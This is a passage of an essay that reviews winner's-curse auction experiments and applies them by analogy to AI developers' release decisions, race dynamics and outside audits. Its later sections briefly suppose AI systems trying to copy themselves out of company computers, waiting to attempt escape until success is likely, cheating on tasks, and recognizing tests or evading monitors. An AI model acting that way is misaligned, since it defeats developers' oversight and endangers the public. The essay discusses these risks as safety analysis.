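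Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the results cast serious doubt on explanations based on beliefs. They acknowledge that people may follow a fixed rule of thumb that produces the same bids as cursed beliefs, or may fail to connect bids with signals even when the bids are their own. Moser (2019) describes two further objections in *Decision-making in complex and uncertain environments*. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Makoto Shimoji argued that the analysis misused some game theory concepts and that wrong beliefs could explain some of the findings. Colin Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey showed that models of wrong beliefs fit the data well if people also make random errors but choose better bids more often than worse ones.

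Random error is plausible here. In the version without the display or the minimum bid, about 31% of students made bids in most rounds that no belief about rivals could justify. But even if the objections are right, telling people how their rival would bid did not help much. The students received no results or explanations, so the experiment does not show whether they could have learned to use this information.

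### Rules that spell out what winning means

In *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning & Belief Formation* (Koch and Penczynski, 2015), 182 participants in Mannheim played, in varying order, an ordinary auction and a restated version with rules changed so that bidders no longer needed contingent reasoning.

In the ordinary auction, one of two bidders received a signal 3 units above the item's value and the other a signal 3 units below it. Neither knew which signal she had. They could bid up to 8 units above or below their signals, and the higher bidder won and paid her own bid. If both bid a similar amount below their signals, the bidder with the high signal wins, so she makes a profit only if her bid is more than 3 units below her signal. In equilibrium, both bid 8 units below their signals.

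In the restated version, both bidders learned the item's two possible values, which were 6 units apart. If their bids differed by less than 6, chance decided who won, and the winner received the lower value. A bidder who bid at least 6 more than the other always won and was equally likely to receive either value. The same bids are best in both versions, but the restated version makes explicit that the winner gets the lower value when the bids are close.

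Koch and Penczynski also made it easier to form beliefs about the opponent by having people play against a computer and telling them it would bid exactly its signal (or, in the restated version, the average of the two values). Some participants played against the computer first and then other people. The table shows how many winners lost money.

| Opponent | Ordinary auction | Restated rules |
|---|---|---|
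| A person | 61% | 32% |
| A person, after practice against the computer | 51% | 28% |
| The computer | 39% | 13% |

When bidders played against other people, restating the rules roughly halved the share of winners who lost money. Playing against the computer also helped, and the two changes together helped most. Koch and Penczynski conclude that contingent reasoning is at least as great an obstacle as forming beliefs. They also think each makes the other harder, because a bidder can't work out what winning means without some idea of how her rival bids.

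The results for individuals support this. In the ordinary auction, 27 of 50 people found roughly the best reply to the computer, yet 17 of these 27 had just made bids against other people that no belief could justify. These 17 could respond sensibly to a known rule but had apparently not worked out what to expect from a person.

The restated version also gave both bidders the same information, whereas bidders in the ordinary auction had private signals. Koch and Penczynski doubt that this mattered, because most participants did not seem to think about their rivals carefully enough to notice. The difference in results between the two versions also appeared when participants played against the computer, whose behavior they knew.

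This experiment comes close to a test of training. The article's estimates imply that people who began with the restated rules later bid about 1.7 units less in the ordinary auction than people who started with it, although nobody saw any results until the end. Practice with rules that spell out the consequences of winning may therefore carry over to an auction whose rules don't, at least when the two tasks are minutes apart and very similar.

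### A second bid after learning who was ahead

Moser left the rules alone and instead told some bidders whether they had won before they bid again. In Regensburg, 72 participants played 15 rounds of a wallet game in which each signal was either low (0 to 10) or high (50 to 60). They then faced the same 15 auctions again, against their opponent's original bids. All of them could change their bids, but only 39 were told whether their first bid had been higher or lower than the opponent's. The other 33 were not.

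Suppose a bidder with a signal of 10 naively bids 40 and learns that she outbid her opponent. If the opponent had a high signal, the item would be worth at least 50, and the opponent would be very unlikely to have bid less than 40. The opponent's signal must therefore be low, which means the item is worth at most 20.

In the first stage, people with low signals lost money in 59% of the auctions they won. People with high signals missed a profitable purchase in 56% of the auctions they lost. The table shows what people did in the second stage when they had information about their first bid.

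| Signal | First bid | Most relevant change | Usually a good idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Higher than the opponent's | 79% bid less | Yes |
| High | Lower than the opponent's | 90% bid more | Yes |
| Low | Lower than the opponent's | 83% bid more | No |
| High | Higher than the opponent's | 42% bid less | No |

The clearest improvement came when people learned that they were ahead with a low signal. Their new bids were 36 percentage points more likely to fall in the range that equilibrium bidders would use than the bids of people without the information. But the information also led people to abandon good bids, and these cases were more common. Overall, the information did not significantly raise profits.

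Moser considers the improvements evidence against cursed equilibrium. A cursed bidder has wrong beliefs but chooses the best bid given those beliefs. Her first bid already allows for both winning and losing, so learning which happened gives her no reason to change it. The same is true of any bidder who responds perfectly to her beliefs, so the improvements also rule out that people had already settled on a best bid with their first bids. Even among participants who received no information, 91% changed at least one bid, which suggests that many were unsure of their first bids.

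The experiment suggests a practical remedy of telling the highest bidder that she is ahead and letting her reconsider. Bazerman and Samuelson proposed something similar after their jar auctions, and contractors sometimes get this chance when they are allowed to withdraw a bid. Moser's results suggest that this helps people who are ahead on weak evidence. Telling the losers that they are behind and inviting them to bid again could hurt them, since most losers in the experiment raised their bids whether or not they should have.

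### A clock that stops at the first bid

In a Dutch auction, bidders can get a similar hint before anyone has won. The price starts high and falls until someone stops it and buys at that price. A bidder about to stop it can see that nobody else has been willing to pay as much, which should make her wonder whether her signal is too high.

In *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) compared this auction with two others, using groups of six. In one, the clock kept falling silently until everyone had stopped it, so nobody knew whether she was the first. The other used ordinary sealed bids. In theory, people should bid the same in all three. The table gives the winner's average profit for signal errors of up to 24 points, each worth 50 cents.

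| | Clock stops at the first bid | Silent clock | Sealed bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | −6.09 | −10.49 | −12.17 |
| Rounds 26–30 | −0.81 | −2.79 | −1.17 |
| All 30 rounds | −2.38 | −7.04 | −5.74 |
| Equilibrium | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |

The open clock, which stopped at the first bid, reduced losses a lot, particularly early on. The silent clock did not, so the improvement can't come from watching a price fall alone. The three formats also produced similar bids when each bidder knew what the item was worth to her, as one would expect if the open clock works by drawing attention to selection.

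By the end, the formats differed much less, partly because more bidders went bankrupt with the silent clock (40%) and sealed bids (38%) than with the open clock (26%). Among bidders who never went bankrupt, Levin and colleagues found that those in all three formats still became more cautious with practice, but the speed of this change no longer differed significantly between formats. The open clock helped beginners avoid early losses, but winners using it were still losing a little on average in the last five rounds.

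A bidder can recognize the problem and still correct too little. In these auctions, bidders had to bid about 17 points below their signal to break even. Levin and colleagues think someone with poor intuition about probability would guess a smaller reduction. To measure the two skills separately, they asked participants questions about colored cards before the auctions.

One question involved two cards, one black on both sides and the other black on one side and white on the other. The computer picked a card and a side at random. If the visible side is black, the hidden side is also black with probability two-thirds, because the all-black card is twice as likely to show black. About 60% of the participants who saw a black side answered 50%.

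Participants also answered a question that required no calculation. They had to say how much an expert should pay to see the visible side before guessing the color of the hidden side, if a correct guess would win her 60 euros. She should pay nothing, because seeing the visible side would not improve her chances over simply guessing black. More than half of the participants said 30 euros or more.

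People who did better on either kind of question shaded their bids more in the silent-clock and sealed-bid auctions, even after adjusting for university entrance test scores. Among those who first saw a black side, the few who answered well on probability bid about 7 points lower. People who made larger errors about the value of information bid higher. Performance on the questions did not predict bids in auctions where each person knew what the item was worth to her. It also predicted profit poorly in the common-value auctions, where much depends on luck.

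These results suggest that training should cover both when to make the correction and how large it should be. Levin and colleagues measured the two skills but did not try to teach them. The open clock helps bidders only to recognize the problem, which may be one reason those who used it still shaded too little.

### Overestimating the prize

All these explanations assume that a bidder starts with a reasonable estimate and then fails to correct it. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) found a different mistake among bidders in experiments with 360 students at New York University.

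Students bid for lottery tickets in groups of four. In the value auctions, they knew the chance that the ticket would pay out and received signals about the size of the prize. In the probability auctions, they knew the prize and received signals about the chance. A 60% chance of 50 credits and a 50% chance of 60 credits are both worth 30 credits on average. Both auctions require the same contingent reasoning, so any difference in bidding between them must have another cause.

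The median bid was about 16 credits above the equilibrium in the value auctions and about 1 credit below it in the probability auctions. Winners lost an average of 24 credits ($4) in the value auctions and 10 credits in the probability auctions.

Neglecting selection could not have caused most of the overbidding in the value auctions. Signals were fairly precise, so a bidder had to subtract only about 1 to 3 credits from her estimate to break even. A naive or fully cursed bidder skips that correction and bids the ticket's expected payoff given her signal, but the median bid was almost 14 credits above that expected payoff.

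Ngangoué and Schotter ran further experiments to find out where the extra credits came from.

- Students who priced the same tickets without any rivals valued both kinds close to their average payoff.
- After 40 auctions, students in the value version overestimated what the tickets would pay on average. When asked to suppose that they had the highest of the four signals, they gave practically the same estimates.
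- Students who answered these questions before any auction gave nearly correct estimates. They also lowered them by about 1 credit when told to suppose that theirs was the highest signal, compared with a correct reduction of 1.7 credits.

Competing for the tickets seems to have inflated the estimates, but only when the size of the prize was uncertain. The researchers suggest that people who want to win may convince themselves that the value is higher, though they did not test this directly.

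In their last experiment, Ngangoué and Schotter tested whether poor estimates cause overbidding by telling students that they had the highest signal and what the ticket was worth on average given that fact. This removed the need to estimate the value or use contingent reasoning. In the value auctions, the median bid was still about 9 credits above the stated value, compared with about 15 above the break-even level in the first experiment. Students correctly expected at least one rival to bid very high, but outbidding that rival could only lose them money on average.

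Ngangoué and Schotter published *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* in the *American Economic Review* in 2023. In *A Comment on The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle (2023)*, Eissa, Rosmer and Yap (2023) rebuilt the analysis in different software and obtained the same figures. They also tested whether the result depended on which bidders were excluded. Ngangoué and Schotter had excluded people who repeatedly bid more than a ticket could pay, which removed 13 of 52 students from the main probability auctions but only 3 of 55 from the value auctions. Eissa and colleagues tried stricter and looser limits, and the gap between the auctions remained. It was about 20 credits among the highest bids, which decide who wins, and too small to distinguish from zero among the lowest.

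The comment confirms the analysis but uses the same participants, so it can't show whether other people would bid the same way. Because the experiment called for only a small correction for selection, it is also limited evidence about auctions that call for a much larger one, such as oil lease auctions.

An experiment published in 2019 by Gary Charness, Dan Levin and David Schmeidler also points to poor estimates. Everyone saw the same information about the item but had to interpret it for themselves, and winners still overpaid. According to Georgalos and colleagues, the results suggest that wrong estimates may explain much more of the loss than a failure to consider what winning reveals. But Levin and colleagues note that many participants bid more than their own estimates, which a poor estimate alone can't explain.

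### People and computers as rivals

Rivalry could explain why people bid more than they think an item is worth. If so, the remedy would be to replace human opponents with computers, or at least to make the competition less personal. In 2008, Wouter van den Bos and colleagues reported that people bid close to the rational amount against a computer but overbid against other people, even when they no longer had to work out the right bid. The researchers concluded that people value defeating another person.

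Koch and Penczynski's participants also did better against a computer, but they knew exactly how it would bid, which made the problem easier as well as less personal. Most of the overbidders in Ivanov and colleagues' experiment did not improve, although they also knew they were facing a computer. That computer copied a complicated set of human bids, while Koch and Penczynski's followed one simple rule. The simplicity of the rule may therefore have mattered more than the absence of a human rival.

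Moser's first-stage results are also hard to explain by a desire to win, because people bid too little with high signals about as often as they bid too much with low ones. The second-stage results give more support to rivalry as an explanation. People who learned that they had been outbid nearly always raised their bids, even when losing had been the better result. By then they were bidding against a computer that replayed the other person's bids, so winning no longer took anything from a human opponent. They may have disliked losing, or taken the higher bid as a sign that the item was worth more without considering what it would be worth if they won.

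## AI developers who may have to decide once, without feedback

The bidders in these experiments risked a few dollars of their own, and most could bid again. A company that releases a dangerous AI system could harm everyone, and if the harm is severe enough, nobody will get another chance to decide. The auction results apply to such a company only by analogy, because none of the auctions involved AI developers or a loss that fell on everyone at once.

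### How the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem related to the winner's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, they take it too often, because only one of them has to overestimate its value. The paper's clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

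AI developers could be in a similar position. Suppose that five companies, none of them reckless or selfish, could each release a certain kind of system, and that its true value to the world is −2 on some scale, so nobody should release it. Each company's estimate can be wrong by up to 4 in either direction, and all errors in that range are equally likely, so the errors average zero. The estimates fall between −6 and 2, and a quarter of that range is above zero. A company that acts on any positive estimate would therefore release the system 25% of the time. If the five companies' errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so at least one releases it 76% of the time.

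Each of the five would have to act only on estimates above about 1.55 to bring the risk back to 25%. This higher threshold would rarely block a good system. If the true value were +2, at least one of the five would still get an estimate above the threshold 98% of the time.

Requiring a higher estimate before going ahead is the counterpart of bid shading, and it requires the same contingent reasoning. A company's decision matters only if the others hold back, so the company should consider what the system would be worth in that case. Suppose the system is equally likely to be worth −2 or +2, and a company's estimate is 1. That estimate fits both values equally well, so the company would put the chance that the system is harmful at 50%. If it learned that the other four estimates were all negative, that chance would rise to 99%.

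Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting when the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1. Rational actors could make this adjustment without talking to each other, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a commentary on the article, stresses that the curse depends on actors failing to make it. The auction experiments show that most people don't make this kind of correction when they first meet the problem.

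### Where the comparison with auctions fails

A bidder can protect herself by offering less, but a developer has no price to lower. It can only decide whether, when, and how widely to release a system. It therefore doesn't have to weigh a lower price against a smaller chance of winning, but researchers also have no break-even bid against which to judge its decision.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a developer keeps much of the gain from a release, while most of the harm would fall on others. If each of the five companies expected a private gain of 1, it would release on any estimate above −1, and the chance of a release would rise from 76% to 90%. Developers also can't pay for damage greater than everything they own. Experimenters largely ruled out limited liability as the main cause of overbidding in the laboratory, but it could give developers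 a strong reason to risk a catastrophe.

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on climate engineering among actors who want different things. Six teams of two people shared a "world", although their instructions did not mention the climate. Each team could add to a common total and lost more money the further the total was from its ideal of 2, 6 or 10. The best total for the group was 6, but the average total was 9.8. The teams that wanted 10 contributed 86% of the total, and the group earned 82% of what it could have.

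Feedback gave those teams no reason to stop, because they were getting what they wanted. All the payoffs were public, so the experiment tests the effect of conflicting interests, not the estimation errors that cause the winner's curse. In another version, where teams could undo each other's work, the average total was almost exactly 6, but it varied so much between rounds that groups earned only 34% of the maximum.

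AI developers' errors are probably not independent either. Companies use similar training methods and tests, so they may overlook the same danger. If all five companies in the example always made the same errors, they would release the harmful system 25% of the time, no more often than one company alone. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among developers much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

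Developers can also watch each other, unlike bidders in a sealed-bid auction. When one holds back, the others may learn something about the danger, though it may also be that its system isn't ready. A rival's release can make developers less cautious. In Moser's experiment, most people with low signals raised their bids after learning that they were behind, which was usually a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors are unable to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never prepared for it. The companies able to release a powerful AI system are therefore likely to be the more optimistic of those that could have built one. Casari and Cason saw something similar in auctions with optional entry, where the overbidders did not stay away.

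### When holding back does not stop a rival

A losing bidder in an auction pays nothing, but a developer that holds back still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. In the example, if one of the five companies never released anything, there would still be a 68% chance that another would release the harmful system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

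In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe can be irrelevant to a company's decision when all companies would share the harm and a rival is certain to go ahead. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, and the first company to release gains 10. If a rival is certain to release, a company that waits expects to lose 20, while one that releases first expects to lose only 10. If the catastrophe were ten times as large, the expected losses would be 200 and 190, and releasing first would still be better by 10.

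The result changes if the rival would also wait. Neither company then expects to lose anything by waiting, but one that releases the system loses an average of 10. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead by default. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead describes competition between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

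*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state weighs the harm from a catastrophe against the benefit of winning. If the harm is great enough, a self-interested state does best to pause. But for some values of harm and benefit, the leader pauses while the state that is behind keeps racing, because it sees a chance to overtake.

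The results of these models depend on whether one actor's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. The models also suggest that better risk estimates may not be enough to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system. A bidder who learns that an item is worth less than she thought has reason to bid less, but a developer in Tan's race would release the system even if it knew the risk exactly.

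Misjudging a rival's progress could still start the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capabilities are hard to count or measure, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If several actors each estimate how close a rival is to superintelligence, the one that most overestimates the rival's progress has the strongest reason to rush.

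### Is there only one try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity could not learn from its first failure to control a superintelligent system, because nobody would survive it. Developers would have to work out their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and those methods would then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, add that the hardest problems of control are likely to appear only in systems that advanced, so developers would have practiced only on easier ones.

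This argument is compatible with developers getting plenty of feedback before the decisive moment. They test systems before release, give them to a few users first, investigate incidents and can withdraw a model that misbehaves. People disagree about whether any of this prepares developers for the case that matters most.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claiming that a system is safe, gives a reason for optimism. It considers a company running many AI subsystems, any of which might cause a catastrophe. If each had an independent chance p of doing so, the total risk from n subsystems would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives 76% for the five companies. The paper rejects this calculation partly because developers may notice failed attempts and react. For instance, if they caught a system competently trying to copy itself out of the company's computers,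 they could shut down all their systems until they had reviewed the case for running them.

Suppose there could be ten such attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. If nobody reacted to the failures, the chance of a catastrophe would be 65%. If developers noticed every failure and stopped for good after the first, it would be 10%. If they noticed only half of the failures and stopped after the first one they noticed, it would be 18%. Responding to near misses can therefore greatly reduce the danger, but it can't remove the risk that the first attempt succeeds.

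The calculation also assumes that early attempts are no more likely to fail than later ones, and that developers respond to what they see. A capable system might not make an attempt until it was likely to succeed, which would leave few near misses to learn from. Tan expects the race to continue even after serious accidents, or "warning shots", because they don't reduce the prize for coming first. The bidders who learned from losses at least had a financial reason to act on what they learned.

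### What bidders needed in order to learn

Bidders in the laboratory improved only slowly, even though they repeated nearly the same decision dozens of times and saw the true value within moments. Few real decision-makers get such frequent and immediate feedback, but AI developers get something similar for common, minor failures. If a system cheats on one task in twenty, developers will find it with a few hundred tests, and they can then change the training and measure again.

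Developers can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a run of good results. A developer that took a 10% risk of catastrophe with each release would still have a 59% chance of getting through five releases unharmed. It would need about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% per release. Buyers in the takeover game faced a milder version of this problem, because a third of their purchases made a profit.

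Bidders could learn from other people's losses only because the experimenters published the winner's signal. Similarly, to learn from incidents at other companies, AI developers would need both a list of the incidents and an account of what each company's tests had shown before the release and why the company had thought the release was safe.

Bidders also needed conditions to stay the same for their experience to help them, since habits that made money in small groups failed in larger ones. Each generation of AI systems may change a developer's problem more than adding three bidders changed the auction. A developer could learn how much testing is enough for weak systems, but that habit could fail once a system can recognize a test or evade its monitors.

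In the laboratory, bankruptcy removed reckless bidders while the others carried on. A shared catastrophe caused by one reckless AI developer would remove the careful developers too, leaving nobody to learn from it. So any developers who look at the record will find no such catastrophe, however great the risks they have taken. Companies can still fail commercially, but if caution slows them down, the careful ones could run out of money first.

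The jar auctions, where winners overpaid on average, are the closest comparison for a first decision made without feedback. A developer has far more at stake than an MBA student bidding on a jar of pennies, and it can spend months on the decision and consult experts. The auctions can't show how likely a developer is to make the same mistake, but they are a reason not to assume that intelligent people will avoid it without help. Discussion may not be enough to prevent it, since in the hard version of the takeover game it made offers worse at first.

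### Aids that could carry over

Some aids worked in the laboratory because they spared bidders from working out what winning implied. The table applies similar ideas to the example with five companies. All the figures assume honest estimates, and the first two columns also assume independent errors. In the last column, everyone, including any reviewers, makes the same error.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful system (−2) | Chance of releasing a beneficial system (+2) | Chance of releasing a harmful system if all errors are the same |
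|---|---|---|---|
| Any company with a positive estimate releases | 76% | 99.9% | 25% |
| Each company also needs a positive estimate from its own reviewer | 28% | 98% | 25% |
| Any company with an estimate above 1.55 releases | 25% | 98% | 6% |
| Companies see the lowest estimate and hold back if it rules out a positive value | 21% | 99.9% | 25% |
| A majority must have positive estimates | 10% | 90% | 25% |
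| The average estimate must be positive | 3% | 97% | 25% |
| All five must have positive estimates | 0.1% | 24% | 25% |

Sharing evidence works well when errors are independent. Suppose no estimate can be wrong by more than 4. If a company has an estimate of 1 and learns that another company's estimate is −5, it knows that the true value is at most −1 and that it should hold back. Announcing the lowest signal helped novice bidders in the same way. The closest equivalent would be for AI developers to publish their most pessimistic credible assessment. But nobody knows the largest possible error in an estimate of AI risk, so one alarming assessment could never prove that developers should hold back, as the estimate of −5 does in this example. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that sharing evidence may be dangerous when the evidence could help someone do harm.

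Seeing others hold back reduced beginners' losses in both ascending and Dutch auctions. AI developers would get this information only if companies disclosed when they had decided not to release a system they could release. At present, rivals might think such a company was behind.

A fixed rule can spare people from reasoning about selection when they decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among other rules, that actors hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. They also describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The microbiologists resumed after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

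Requiring everyone's consent prevents nearly all harmful releases in the table, but it also blocks most beneficial ones. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor now decides for everyone. They also consider the objection that much of history's progress came from people who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that people outside the group might have voted for the leak.

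*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that unanimous juries in the laboratory convicted fewer innocent people than juries that decided by majority. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had predicted that unanimous juries could convict more, which was a theoretical reason to doubt that unanimity works as well as the table suggests. On a jury that has to be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who considers this may decide that the others' evidence outweighs her own doubts and vote to convict too. The experiment is some evidence that requiring unanimous approval can prevent harmful decisions even if it complicates the reasoning.

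Laying out the consequences of a decision may help even without a vote. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theoretical paper that compares its predictions with earlier experiments, attributes people's better choices among Charness and Levin's lotteries to having the consequences laid out. A safety team could do the same for its board by stating how likely the system is to be harmful if every other capable company would decline to release it. In the earlier example, the board would see 99% instead of 50%.

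### Outside review at the end of 2026

The first detailed outside reviews show that developers have far less evidence than the bidders had. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the evaluation group METR in October 2026, assessed a claim by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

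METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that the same methods will work on more capable models.

The review also shows the value of access to unpublished evidence. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weak monitoring matters to the dispute over whether developers get only one try, because the hopeful reply depends on developers noticing failed attempts.

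A review can also fail because nobody involved understands the argument for safety. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about rushed decisions and AI-written documents that look coherent without reflecting anyone's understanding. They want the person who approves a release to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried their method on two scenarios, one based on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but have not yet tested decision-makers. Such a test could include contingent reasoning, for example by asking what the approver would conclude if every other company had turned down a similar system.

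Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers of a critical statement cited this decision in November. The example with five companies partly supports both the decision and its critics. If only one company adopts the higher threshold of 1.55, the chance of a harmful release falls only from 76% to 70%, so restraint by a single company does little to reduce the risk. But a commitment made in advance restrains a company when its own estimate is too optimistic, which it can't recognize at the time. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the problem is trust, a promise to pause when others do would be more useful, provided outsiders could verify it.

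Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to regular outside scrutiny. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

In the table, adding a reviewer at each company reduces the chance of a harmful release from 76% to 28%, but only because the reviewer's errors are independent and a negative opinion stops the release. An auditor who relies on the company's own tests may repeat its mistakes, and one who can only advise may not stop a release. The curse would return if a company could ask several auditors and use the most favorable opinion. With four auditors who each approve a harmful system 25% of the time, at least one would approve it 68% of the time. Companies could prevent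 this by choosing their auditor before the tests begin and publishing every opinion they receive. If auditors also told each other when they had objected to a system, they would have some of the information that an ascending auction gives bidders.
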